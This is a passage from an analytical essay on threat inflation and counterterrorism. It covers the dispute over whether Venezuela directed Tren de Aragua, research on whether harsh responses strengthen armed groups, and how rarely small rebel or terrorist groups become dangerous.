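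Officials also kept warning about terrorism. In 2010 they announced that a large organised attack had become less likely. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, still said the threat was "in some ways" at its highest since September 11, because al-Qaeda's branches could now innovate on their own. Attention also shifted to home-grown terrorists as the idea of large numbers of foreign operatives lost credibility. This is close to Friedman's prediction that agencies will look for new enemies when the old ones fade, although lone attackers later killed far more people than the critics expected.

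Public fear also leaves much of the government's response unexplained. It may have obliged the government to do something, but as Mueller himself points out, no voter demanded that travellers take off their shoes or that officials put concrete posts outside so many buildings. Britain, Canada and Australia spend much less in proportion to their size, and their politicians don't seem to have suffered for it. Mueller and Stewart argue in a 2018 Cato Institute paper that since neither spending nor speeches have reduced the fear, officials might as well spend the money where it saves the most lives. Officials haven't done so, which suggests that something besides public opinion determines where the money goes. Agencies' interests are a plausible explanation.

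### Did Venezuela direct Tren de Aragua?

A 2025 dispute over the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua was about a legal requirement and had little to do with budgets. The gang formed in a prison around 2007 and spread through South America. President Trump wanted to deport suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The act applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so it mattered whether the gang was acting for Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro.

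In the White House's *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act* (2025), Trump declared that Tren de Aragua had thousands of members, many of whom had infiltrated the United States and were conducting "irregular warfare" there. He said the gang worked with the Cártel de los Soles, which he described as a drug-trafficking and terrorist enterprise sponsored by Maduro's government. The Daily Herald reported that he also accused the gang of invading the country "at the direction" of that government.

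The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, had already concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* reconstructs the sequence from press reports. Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, asked for an assessment of the gang in late January, the council delivered it in late February, and Trump issued his proclamation in mid-March. After the New York Times reported the assessment, the Justice Department opened a leak investigation and the deputy attorney general called the article inaccurate.

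On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the council to "rethink" its assessment. He argued that flooding another country with migrants, some of them violent gang members, was the act of a hostile nation even if Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. On 3 April he reportedly wrote that the document needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president.

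The new version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), kept the main conclusion. The analysts wrote that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. They thought the government sometimes tolerated the gang and that some officials might work with it for money. But the government had cleared the gang out of its prison base in 2023 and saw it as a threat. Because the gang's cells were small and loosely organised, it was highly unlikely to be coordinating large-scale migrant smuggling.

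FBI analysts accepted the overall assessment but believed that some Venezuelan officials were helping members reach the United States and using them as proxies to undermine public safety there. They based this on interviews with detained migrants, which most of the other agencies did not find credible because the detainees had reasons to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

CSIS gives two possible explanations for Kent's request: he may have been pressing the analysts to support the president's policy, or he may have wanted them to consider interviews that had come in since February. Asking for a second look is normal. A spokesperson for Gabbard's office called the New York Times's account of the emails "false and fabricated", and the office later accused the council's acting chair and his deputy of politicising intelligence themselves, which CSIS finds very hard to believe. The reported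 email of 3 April supports the first explanation. The FBI's dissent does too, because it dates the reports it relied on to February 2024, a year before the first assessment, though other interviews may have been more recent.

Trump's claim that Venezuela directed the gang went further than the agencies' joint conclusion, and the FBI's dissent supports only a weaker claim about some officials. The administration can reply that the president may weigh the evidence differently from his analysts. Its lawyer told a federal appeals court in January 2026 that judges should accept the president's finding of an invasion, according to The Independent's *Would President Donald Trump deport The Beatles?* (2026).

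The courts have not settled the matter. In September 2025 a panel of the appeals court found "no invasion or predatory incursion", as TRT World's *US court blocks Trump's use of 1798 wartime law* reported. The full court later set that ruling aside, and in August 2026 it dismissed the case because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs under other laws, according to La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026). A Supreme Court order still forbids removals under the 1798 act without notice and a chance to object.

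The policy may have shaped the claim, as in Kaufmann's account of Iraq, or the dispute may be an honest disagreement about how far to trust a set of interviews. Friedman's theory fits less well in either case, because he expects intelligence agencies to bend towards the views of the president they serve, and most of these analysts did not.

### When officials play a danger down

The same motives can make officials understate a threat. Friedman notes that a president who wants to cut the military budget has reason to admit that the country is safe. One who wants a war will exaggerate the enemy but play down the danger of the war itself, and one who wants to end a war will do the reverse. A president who needs money to counter a new threat may play down an old one. Agencies can also have reason to neglect a problem. He suggests that the Coast Guard might be reluctant to emphasise terrorism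 if that would take it away from patrolling harbours.

Leaders may also want credit for success. Dick Cheney claimed that the measures taken after September 11 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives, which let him boast of the results while still presenting the danger as large. A leader who has announced that a group is beaten will find this harder, because each sign of its recovery will embarrass him.

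Rivalry between the services can also restrain exaggeration. If the army overstates an enemy's strength to win money for more soldiers, the air force may dispute the claim to protect its own share. Friedman thinks this happens less than it should, because the services have received roughly the same shares of the defence budget every year since the Kennedy administration. They therefore gain more from a larger total budget than from attacking each other's claims.

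These incentives do not always determine what officials say. After the last American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, the administration had an obvious interest in playing down the danger there, yet the Pentagon's Colin Kahl told senators that a renewed threat could emerge sooner than other senior officials had said.

### Do budgets cause the exaggeration?

A serious danger would produce both larger budgets and more warnings, so finding the two together proves little. Comparing people who see the same evidence but have different interests is more useful. In 1968 the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Air Force were more pessimistic about the consequences of defeat in Vietnam than the rest of the intelligence agencies. This fits Friedman's view that the military services' analysts have more reason to exaggerate than the CIA's. But Sheehan had the same budget to protect as his superiors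 and still concluded that al-Qaeda was weak.

Researchers could also study budget cuts made for reasons unrelated to the threat, such as the caps Congress put on defence spending to reduce the deficit. They would count an agency's public warnings before and after the cut and compare them with those of agencies that kept their money. If the agency that lost money began to describe the same groups as more dangerous without new evidence, that would be good reason to think the cut was responsible.

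Officials came to predict a large attack less often, even though counter-terrorism spending stayed high. Friedman's theory doesn't easily explain this. He could answer that an agency with a secure budget doesn't need to frighten anyone. But then his theory would fit both more alarm and less, unless he could say in advance which budgets were in danger.

Secret assessments can show whether officials believed what they told the public. If the assessments were much less alarming than the public statements, that would suggest officials exaggerated on purpose. Even if the two matched, budgets could still be a cause, since an agency that promotes its most alarmed analysts will end up with leaders who believe their own warnings. Testing for this would require an agency's old forecasts and personnel records, to compare how often it promoted analysts who had rightly played a threat down with how often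 it promoted those who had wrongly played it up.

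## Can overreaction make a small group stronger?

Exaggerating the threat from a small group can waste money on the wrong enemy. It can also help the group, if the alarm leads to a response so harsh that people who had ignored the group begin to support it. Some groups attack because they hope for such a response, a strategy that political scientists call provocation.

Kydd and Walter explain in *The Strategies of Terrorism* why a weak group might want a government to overreact. A group that hopes to overthrow a government usually hates it far more than most citizens do, but needs their support to win. So the group attacks, hoping the army will hit back and kill civilians in the group's home territory. The survivors may then decide the radicals were right about the government. Kydd and Walter's example is Spain, which for years answered attacks by the separatist group ETA with repression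 of the Basque community. Many Basques turned against the government even though they did not condone the attacks.

### What bystanders learn from a harsh response

*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models this idea mathematically. An extremist faction decides whether to attack, the government decides how to respond, and the population decides whom to support. People don't know how much the government cares about their welfare, so they judge it by its response. In Kydd and Walter's summary, a government that could have responded precisely but chose not to reveals that it is unconcerned about its citizens. The government's violence also damages the economy, which in the model helps extremists compete with moderates.

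Suppose, with invented numbers, that villagers think there is a 60 per cent chance that the government cares about them. They think a caring government would respond harshly to an attack 20 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one 80 per cent of the time. Their estimate that the government cares should then fall to 27 per cent after a harsh response, or rise to 86 per cent after a restrained one. The group therefore takes a risk by attacking, because a government that responds with restraint can become more popular than it was before.

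The result changes if the villagers think the army has no precise weapons and little idea where the group is hiding. They might expect a harsh response from a caring government 80 per cent of the time and from an indifferent one 90 per cent of the time. A harsh response would then lower their estimate of the chance that the government cares only from 60 to 57 per cent. So the same civilian deaths should reduce support for a government more if people believe it had an alternative.

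Bystanders may also join a group for their own safety. If soldiers kill only people they suspect of helping the guerrillas, a farmer can protect himself by staying out of the war. But if the soldiers shell whole villages, staying out protects him much less, and he may be safer with guerrillas who know where to hide.

### Why a government might respond harshly anyway

Kydd and Walter think a harsh response sometimes makes sense. If it kills the group's leaders and most of its fighters, terrorism may fall even if it turns some moderates into radicals. A harsh response may also deter other groups from attacking.

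Domestic politics can also push a government to overreact. Infiltrating a cell, sharing intelligence with allies and arresting suspects are precise methods, but voters seldom see them, so an elected leader who has to show he is acting may prefer air strikes. Kydd and Walter suspect that hawkish governments are under the most pressure, because their supporters demand action. They concede that the opposite could be true, since voters may trust a hawk to work quietly but expect a dove to prove himself.

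A government may also misread what the group is trying to do. Some groups want to wear the enemy down until it gives in, which Kydd and Walter call attrition. Giving in to one such group may encourage others, which is a reason to retaliate. But a group can pursue attrition and provocation at once, and retaliation that hurts civilians then brings it recruits. Kydd and Walter believe al-Qaeda was pursuing both in 2001.

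By their account, provocation works only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government that strictly obeys the law will not overreact, and one willing to commit genocide will destroy the people the group hopes to recruit. This makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain almost any failed provocation by saying the government was too gentle or too brutal. A fair test has to compare places that suffered different amounts of violence in the same war.

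### Bombing in Vietnam

In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) made such a comparison for more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. American officers stationed in the districts filled in regular questionnaires, which the military used to rate each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers took the locations of bomb strikes from pilots' reports and counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one strike landed within two kilometres of its centre.

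Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 per cent of those bombed had become contested or passed to the government by December, compared with half of those not bombed.

These figures don't prove that bombing helped the Viet Cong, because American aircraft mostly bombed places where it was already strong. Hamlets under full Viet Cong control suffered about ten times as many strikes as those under full government control. But bombing still favoured the Viet Cong after Kocher and colleagues allowed for who controlled the surrounding district and matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones.

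They then tried to isolate the effect of bombing with instrumental variables. They used each hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict how heavily it would be bombed in September, and tested whether the predicted bombing explained who controlled it in December. This works only if, once we know the September rating, the earlier ratings affect December control solely through the bombing. That is doubtful because one month's rating is an imperfect measure of who controlled a hamlet, so the earlier ratings probably contain extra information. One version of the calculation also implies that being bombed moves a hamlet an impossible nine-plus points on the five-point scale.

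Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a cleaner comparison. The military's computers combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it for use in targeting air strikes. Two hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but rounding put them in different categories, which exposed them to different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Because the hamlets differed so little beforehand, the comparison gives much better evidence that the bombing caused these changes.

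### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Soldiers also kill civilians by accident. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied what happened after such deaths in Iraq's 104 districts, week by week, from February 2004 to February 2009. They argued that chance largely determines whether a stray bullet or piece of shrapnel kills someone, after accounting for how violent the district already is. The number of insurgent attacks in a district barely changed from one week to the next, but the number of civilians the American-led Coalition killed was nearly unpredictable.

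One analysis compared weeks that came after similar patterns of violence. Each civilian killed by the Coalition led to about 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical fatal incident killed two civilians, so in an average district of about 277,000 people it led to roughly 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on the Coalition tended to fall, though the evidence for this was weaker.

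Condra and Shapiro think Iraqis punished whichever side had killed civilians by changing how much they told the Coalition about the insurgents. Two findings support this. The extra attacks were shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can most easily report, rather than long-range rocket or mortar fire. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) also shows from declassified records that the Coalition received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians.

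The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Condra and Shapiro's main regression, which uses all the weeks, gives fewer than 0.003 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each death, about a sixtieth of the other estimate. Their earlier paper with two colleagues, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), found no such reaction in Iraq. It did find one in Afghanistan, where the violence rose only after some time. This delay suggests that the insurgents were gaining recruits, not just losing fewer men to informers.

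### Shelling in Chechnya

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Russia's war in Chechnya. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) paired villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell, and compared insurgent attacks before and after. Attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people or destroyed more property did not lead to more attacks.

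Lyall gives a good reason to distrust stories of brutality creating enemies. In 1941 Soviet partisans destroyed a German convoy near the Russian village of Liakhovo, and German troops razed the village. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74, but it might have risen anyway. To tell, we would need to know what happened near a similar village that the Germans left alone. Historians also hear from people who took up arms after an atrocity, but seldom from those who considered it and lost their nerve.

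He suggests two ways indiscriminate violence can weaken insurgents. It can drive away the villagers who feed and pay them. It can also turn the villagers against them, because people see that the insurgents attract shellfire and cannot protect anyone from it. In other wars villagers have begged rebels to stop fighting nearby, gone over to the government or formed militias to keep the rebels out.

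Kocher and colleagues call Lyall's study extremely careful and offer two explanations for the difference. Chechen fighters were organised locally, so their neighbours could pressure them, whereas the Viet Cong received orders and support from outside the village. The two studies also measured different things. Insurgents may launch few attacks in a village because they have lost it, or because they control it so completely that they don't need to fight there.

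Shelling could also appear to reduce violence that it had only moved or delayed. If angry young men left a shelled village to fight elsewhere, attacks would fall in that village and rise in others, possibly including the villages used for comparison. Insurgents might also wait before they retaliate. Lyall discusses both possibilities.

The findings from Vietnam and Chechnya can both be true. Dell and Querubin's comparison, which is close to an experiment, found that bombing in Vietnam strengthened the insurgents as a political organisation. Lyall's comparison shows that shelling in Chechnya can reduce attacks where it falls. A commander who judges his artillery by the next month's attacks could therefore be making the war longer.

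### From the invasion of Iraq to the Islamic State

The group that later became Islamic State grew up in Iraq after the American invasion of 2003. Its founder, the Jordanian militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, led a small network before the war. He swore loyalty to Osama bin Laden only in October 2004, and his followers became known as al-Qaeda in Iraq. After an American air strike killed him in 2006, they declared an Islamic State of Iraq, and in 2014 the group took Mosul.

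Kydd and Walter, writing during these events, thought al-Qaeda's provocation was working. They cited a 2004 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which found that the invasion had greatly boosted al-Qaeda's recruitment and fundraising. They also quoted bin Laden's boast that year that it had been "easy for us to provoke this administration".

The boast is weak evidence of a plan because it came after the invasion had gone badly for the Americans. Kydd and Walter themselves note that the Bush administration had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before September 11. The attacks probably made the war politically possible, but the war was not simply a reaction to them. Al-Qaeda's core, which carried out the attacks, also gained less from the war than its Iraqi branch did. The core spent the following years in hiding, while the branch grew and then broke away.

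Several decisions contributed to that growth, and not all of them followed from the invasion.

| Event | Likely effect on the group | Would it have happened without the invasion? |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion removes Saddam Hussein's government, 2003 | Gave it a country to operate in and American troops to attack | – |
| The occupation authority dissolves the Iraqi army, 2003 | Left many trained men unemployed and angry | No, but the occupiers could have kept the army |
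| Sunni tribes turn against the group, from 2006 | Nearly destroyed it | No |
| Syria's civil war begins, 2011 | Gave it territory, weapons and recruits | Probably |
| American troops leave Iraq, 2011 | Relieved the pressure on it | No, but they could have stayed longer |
| Iraq's government represses Sunni protests, 2013 | Made Sunnis less willing to resist it | No, but Iraq's leaders had a choice |

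Without the invasion, al-Qaeda would almost certainly not have had a large organisation in Iraq in 2006. Hussein's police state did not tolerate armed rivals, and the group's main appeal was that it was fighting an occupation. It is harder to say whether something like Islamic State would have existed in 2014. Syria's war would probably have attracted jihadists anyway, but they would have lacked an experienced organisation in neighbouring Iraq.

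The tribes' revolt also shows that the invasion did not make the group's later success inevitable. Analysts disagree about why the tribes revolted. Some think people in the western province of Anbar were sick of foreign militants killing civilians, while others, as Condra and Shapiro note, think local militias that had been fighting the Americans switched sides. If the first explanation is right, the jihadists turned people against them by killing civilians, the same mistake they hoped to provoke their enemies into making.

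Islamic State, which owed much of its early growth to the war in Iraq, later inspired the attacks in Orlando and New Orleans. The war therefore probably led to some American deaths at home, although we can't know how many attackers would have found another cause without Islamic State.

### Harm that needs no provocation

An overreaction can do great harm even if it doesn't bring the group any recruits. After September 11, some Americans died on the roads because they drove instead of flying. The hijackers didn't need to plan those deaths, and no government ordered people to drive. To estimate such deaths, researchers have to work out how many people would have died on the roads in an ordinary year, so the total depends on how much of the extra driving they attribute to fear.

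The war in Iraq killed many more people. Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation, collects reports of civilian deaths from the media, hospitals and morgues. The version of its records that Condra and Shapiro used includes 59,245 civilian deaths between March 2003 and June 2009 that could be placed in a particular district. That is about 20 times the toll of September 11. The figure is a minimum, since the researchers took the lowest number whenever reports differed, and some deaths go unrecorded. It also leaves out soldiers, and people who died because the war had wrecked their hospital or water supply.

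Coalition forces killed a minority of these people. Insurgents generally killed more, and many others died in violence between Sunnis and Shias. Counting only the deaths the Coalition caused directly gives a far lower figure than counting everyone who would have lived without the invasion. To judge the decision to invade, we should use the wider count and subtract the people Hussein's government would have killed had it survived.

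The financial costs raise similar problems, because a total of spending in a war's early years omits later medical care for wounded soldiers and interest on the debt, and extra security spending at home has to be added separately. Kydd and Walter point out that such costs can help a group trying to wear its enemy down, because it doesn't matter to the group whether it destroys the money or the enemy wastes it. They therefore advise governments not to overstate the threat and to avoid expensive programmes of doubtful value.

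### Which responses weaken a group?

Force can weaken an armed group. The campaigns against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and against Islamic State killed civilians, but they also took away places where the groups could train, recruit and plan. The invasion of Iraq gave armed groups such places, because it destroyed the government and left nobody able to control the country.

Civilians care most about whether staying out of the fight will keep them safe. Kydd and Walter recommend that governments target terrorists and their immediate backers while sparing everyone else. They favour clearing and holding one area at a time where rebels kill people who cooperate with the state, even if that leaves other areas to the rebels for a while. If an army sweeps through a village and then leaves, the rebels can take revenge on anyone who helped it.

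Restraint also has risks. *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, a study by Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth, compared Israel's repressive and conciliatory actions towards Palestinians across three periods, from the First Intifada, the uprising that began in 1987, to the Second, which began in 2000. In the first two periods, small numbers of conciliatory actions led to more terrorism. A government that makes one or two gestures and stops when the attacks continue may therefore give up too early to learn whether conciliation works.

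Precise methods require good information, and governments are most tempted to punish whole communities when they have little of it. Inflated estimates add to the temptation, because an official who believes that thousands of operatives are hiding among a country's Muslims has more reason to treat Muslims in general as suspects. But many of the FBI's tips about plots came from Muslims, and people are less likely to offer tips if they expect the police to treat them as suspects.

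## How many armed groups ever grow into a danger to the state?

Officials who overreact to a small group often do so because they understandably expect it to grow, as al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hamas did. But people remember those three because they grew, and far fewer people can name a rebel group that broke up after two months.

Choosing cases by how they turned out is called selection on the outcome. A list of groups that became dangerous can show what governments missed, but not how often small groups become dangerous, because it leaves out the ones that governments were right to ignore. It is also a poor guide to warning signs. If many dangerous groups had a foreign sponsor, sponsorship looks like a warning sign, but the list omits the sponsored groups that never became a danger to the state. Egypt, Iraq and Libya all gave substantial support to the Palestinian Abu Nidal Organization,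 for example, but it never escalated its campaign to civil war, as Rubin and Malone (2024) point out in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*.

### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

Groups that fail early leave few records. In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), the political scientist Janet Lewis reviewed 189 statistical articles on civil conflict from ten leading journals and found that 147 relied on one of four data sets. None of the four is designed to cover the first stages of a conflict. They include a group only once the news media have reported at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year.

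Lewis tried to trace every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that failed too early to appear in most histories. She found sixteen, of which only four became what she calls viable threats to the government. A poster on the research, *Initiating Insurgency*, defines a viable group as one that keeps a base in the country for three months with at least 100 troops. The other twelve never held a base there for more than a month or two.

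So a quarter of the groups became a threat, by a fairly low standard. The rate would look much higher in the usual data sets, which omit many of the groups. One of the most widely used, from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, includes only seven of the sixteen. If all four viable groups are among those seven, more than half of Uganda's rebel groups would seem to have become a serious threat. Another, the Correlates of War, lists only the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), so the rate would be 100 per cent.

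None of the sixteen groups overthrew the government, but that result depends on the start date. Lewis starts her count in 1986 because President Yoweri Museveni took power that year, at the head of a rebel army. If she had started a few years earlier, the count would have included at least one rebel victory.

Uganda is only one country, and Lewis's argument applies mainly to the countryside of weak states, where groups can form without the authorities noticing. But her wider data suggest that records for other countries have gaps too. According to a review from PRIO, she counted 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and only 32 per cent of them appear in the Uppsala and Oslo data.

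### What became of 648 terrorist groups

Jones and Libicki's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists 648 groups from around the world that existed at some time between 1968 and 2006. To qualify, a group needed some kind of command structure and had to use political violence against non-combatants to frighten a wider audience. The list therefore includes tiny cells and insurgent armies, but not rebels who attacked only soldiers.

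| What had happened by 2006 | Groups | Share of all 648 | Share of the 268 that ended without splintering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 38% | – |
| Splintered, with members joining or founding other groups | 136 | 21% | – |
| Turned to non-violent politics | 114 | 18% | 43% |
| Police or intelligence services broke the group up | 107 | 17% | 40% |
| Achieved its goals | 27 | 4% | 10% |
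| Military force defeated it | 20 | 3% | 7% |

Jones and Libicki give the victory rate as 10 per cent. They exclude groups that splintered, because the members went on using terrorism under other names. A forecast for a new group should include those groups, which lowers the rate to 27 out of 404, or about 7 per cent. Among all 648 groups it is 4 per cent, but that counts every group still active in 2006 as a failure, including the Taliban, who took Kabul in 2021.

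Victory is also a poor measure of danger. Most of the winning groups wanted something narrow, such as a policy change or a piece of territory, and terrorism usually had little to do with their success. Several Armenian groups count as victorious because the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. No group that wanted a social revolution or an empire achieved it. But some groups that ended by turning to politics had been very dangerous. The FMLN in El Salvador and Renamo in Mozambique fought long civil wars before they signed peace agreements.

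Size may be a better measure. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and only 30 of the 648, just under 5 per cent, ever had more than 10,000. Big groups won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely did. But peak size doesn't help an official assessing a group of forty people, because he won't know it until later.

The true share of large groups is probably even lower. Jones and Libicki used a database that RAND and a partner institute had built from media reports, and until 1998 it tracked only international attacks. It probably missed many small groups that attacked only at home, especially in poor countries with few reporters.

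### Do 90 per cent of groups fail within a year?

In 1992 the terrorism scholar David Rapoport wrote that perhaps as many as 90 per cent of terrorist groups last less than a year. Nobody had a global data set at the time. Dozens of later studies repeated the figure, and most scholars who cite it seem unaware that Rapoport limited the claim to left-wing groups in 2004.

In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) checked that figure against the eight largest global data sets, which together cover 1968 to 2013. Depending on the data set, 25 to 74 per cent of groups did not outlast their first year, with an average of 52 per cent. Left-wing groups failed somewhat more often than religious or ethnic ones, but still far less than 90 per cent of the time.

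Most of the variation seems to come from how researchers made their lists. In the three data sets with around 600 groups each, including Jones and Libicki's, between 25 and 28 per cent of groups failed in the first year. In the three with more than 2,000 groups each, between 68 and 74 per cent did. The shorter lists probably miss short-lived groups. The longer ones may count the same group several times under different names, and they include some drug cartels. Phillips does not claim to know which figure is closest to the truth.

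The data sets differ even more over longer periods. In one of the large ones, by Laura Dugan, 78 per cent of the groups that survived their first year were gone before their tenth. In one of the small ones, by Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, it was 35 per cent. Combined with the first-year survival rates, these figures imply that roughly 6 per cent of new groups last ten years in Dugan's data and 48 per cent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's.

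Phillips measured only how long groups last, and a dozen people can keep a group going for decades without threatening any government. Rubin and Malone address the question more directly. They use a newer data set, which Malone compiled, of armed groups around the world between 1970 and 2012, including those below the usual threshold of 25 deaths. They report that most groups disappear without getting beyond assassinations, attacks on civilians and the occasional raid.

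### What a warning sign is worth

The share of groups that become dangerous therefore depends on which groups are counted and what "dangerous" means. About 4 or 5 per cent of Jones and Libicki's terrorist groups qualify if the test is victory or an army of 10,000, while 25 per cent of groups in Uganda qualify if the test is a base and 100 troops. Officials can't do much about the base rate, but they can look for early signs that a group is likely to become dangerous.

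Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 new groups become dangerous. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a stock of stolen rifles, appears in 80 per cent of the groups that become dangerous and in 20 per cent of the rest.

| | Becomes dangerous | Stays harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Doesn't show it | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

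A group that shows the sign has about a 17 per cent chance of becoming dangerous (4 in 23), compared with about 1 per cent for a group without it. The sign is useful, but an official who treats all 23 groups that show it as dangerous will be wrong about 19 of them.

Investigators looking back after a disaster would probably see this sign differently. If they studied only the five groups that became dangerous, they would find that four had stolen rifles, and they might conclude, especially with hindsight, that officials had ignored an obvious warning. They would not consider the 19 harmless groups that also stole rifles.

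A group with the sign would have an even chance of becoming dangerous only if the sign appeared in about 4 of the 95 harmless groups instead of 19. If a second sign is as informative as the first and independent of it, a group that shows both has about a 46 per cent chance of becoming dangerous. But more than a third of the dangerous groups would lack at least one of the signs. Real signs are also seldom independent, because a group that has money, for instance, is more likely to have rifles and a hideout.

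If 25 of every 100 groups became dangerous, as in Uganda, a group that showed the first sign alone would have a 57 per cent chance of doing so. The base rate is different for an analyst who hears only of groups that have already killed people than for one who hears of every group that forms, so the same sign should worry them to different degrees.

### Do real signs do better?

RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, lists four things a small group must do to become an insurgency: create an identity that matters politically, take up a cause that is popular beyond its members, dominate its rivals, and find a sanctuary from the police and the army. Violence helps with all four but can backfire, since few people support it.

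These are sensible things to watch, but some appear late, since a group that has beaten its rivals and holds a safe refuge has already done much of its growing. Byman illustrates the argument with three cases of success and failure, far too few to show how often failed groups got just as far. A US Government (2012) guide for intelligence analysts has its own indicators, based on earlier manuals, academic work and case studies. It is meant for evaluating an insurgency, so it will be most useful once one exists.

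The available figures give no reason to think that early bloodshed is a better warning sign than the invented one, though they allow only a rough test. Lewis and Rangazas (2025), in *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?*, report that about 42 per cent of the groups that later fought a large civil war caused fewer than 25 battle deaths in their first year. A threshold of 25 deaths would therefore catch about 58 per cent of these groups and miss the rest. Among African rebel groups in general, fewer than a quarter carried out an attack with that many deaths in their first year. If both figures applied to the invented 100 groups, a group that reached the threshold would have a chance of about 12 per cent, or somewhat more, of becoming dangerous. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different data sets that measure deaths in slightly different ways.

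Lewis and Rangazas explain why small attacks reveal so little about who is behind them and what they want. A raid on a rural police post gets a new group weapons and shows it how quickly the state reacts. This is useful to would-be revolutionaries and robbers alike, and neither has much reason to announce itself. Mozambique's government at first dismissed the Islamist insurgency in the north as crime. Before El Salvador's civil war, observers couldn't tell whether guerrillas, ordinary criminals or off-duty army officers were behind the attacks.

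Watching for protests would not help much in such places, because only about 11 per cent of the African groups formed within a year of a nearby protest. Syria's civil war did begin with months of mostly peaceful demonstrations, and Lewis and Rangazas accept that armed groups may emerge from protests more often in cities and in stronger states.

Groups with foreign sponsors are more likely to fight civil wars, but Rubin and Malone found that knowing about a sponsor adds little to predictions once the group's other characteristics are known. Governments seem to choose groups that are already well organised, for example those with a political wing or members who have been in combat. Those characteristics may therefore be better warning signs than sponsorship. But the data describe each group only once, rather than year by year, so it is unclear whether a group had a political wing before it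 grew, which would have made the wing a warning, or set one up afterwards.

Lewis offers a different kind of sign, the ethnic makeup of the area around the group. A new rebel group is so weak that even a poor state can destroy it if a few villagers say where it is. Villagers decide whether to inform based on what their relatives have told them about the rebels. Favourable rumours spread more easily where most people belong to one ethnic group, so fewer people inform there than in mixed areas. Groups form in both kinds of area, but she argues that only those in areas with one main ethnic group are likely to survive. An official could check an area's ethnic makeup on the day he first heard of a group, which is an advantage over most of the other signs. Sixteen groups are too few to estimate how many false alarms this sign would produce elsewhere.

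Phillips (2014), in *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity*, found that groups that cooperate with others tend to last longer, particularly in capable and less democratic states. Cooperation may be worth watching too, although it predicts how long a group survives rather than how dangerous it becomes.

### Would the failed groups have failed anyway?

Defenders of early action can object that many of these groups failed because a state stopped them, so the base rate already includes the effect of state responses. In Uganda, the twelve groups that failed were either destroyed or forced across a border. Police, intelligence services and armies ended 127 of the groups Jones and Libicki studied, nearly half of the 268 that ended without splintering.

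This objection is important because policing can make groups look less dangerous than they would be if left alone. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new groups would become dangerous if everyone left them alone, and that the police stop 15 of those. The record will show that only 5 in 100 become dangerous. If a minister concludes from this that such groups are mostly harmless and cuts the police unit that deals with them, as many as 20 of the next 100 may become dangerous.

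Lewis's work gives some evidence that the response does matter. Groups in different parts of Uganda faced the same government and started out in much the same way, but those whose neighbours kept quiet were more likely to survive. If groups mostly collapsed on their own, informers should make little difference. (The two kinds of area may differ in other ways, of course, such as how much people there resent the government.)

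But the responses that worked were mostly modest. Jones and Libicki found that policing was quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never worked against larger ones. That is a good reason to investigate small groups early. The findings give little support to sending an army after them, since military force was the main cause in only 7 per cent of the cases where a group ended.

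States can also make small groups stronger, as American bombing did in Vietnam. Byman thinks the state's reaction is often the most important factor in whether a movement succeeds, and he warns governments against overreacting. Some groups that became dangerous might have failed if the government had handled them better. The share of groups that would become dangerous if states didn't respond at all could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded share.

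Museveni also deterred new groups, according to Merriman's (2020) report on a talk by Lewis. He built an intelligence network with a security representative in every village, after which people stopped trying to start rebellions. Lewis noted the downside, that Uganda is a very repressive country with few civil liberties. The policy also affects the base rate, but it is hard to say in which direction, because any group that still tries to form under such surveillance may be unusually determined or unusually foolish.

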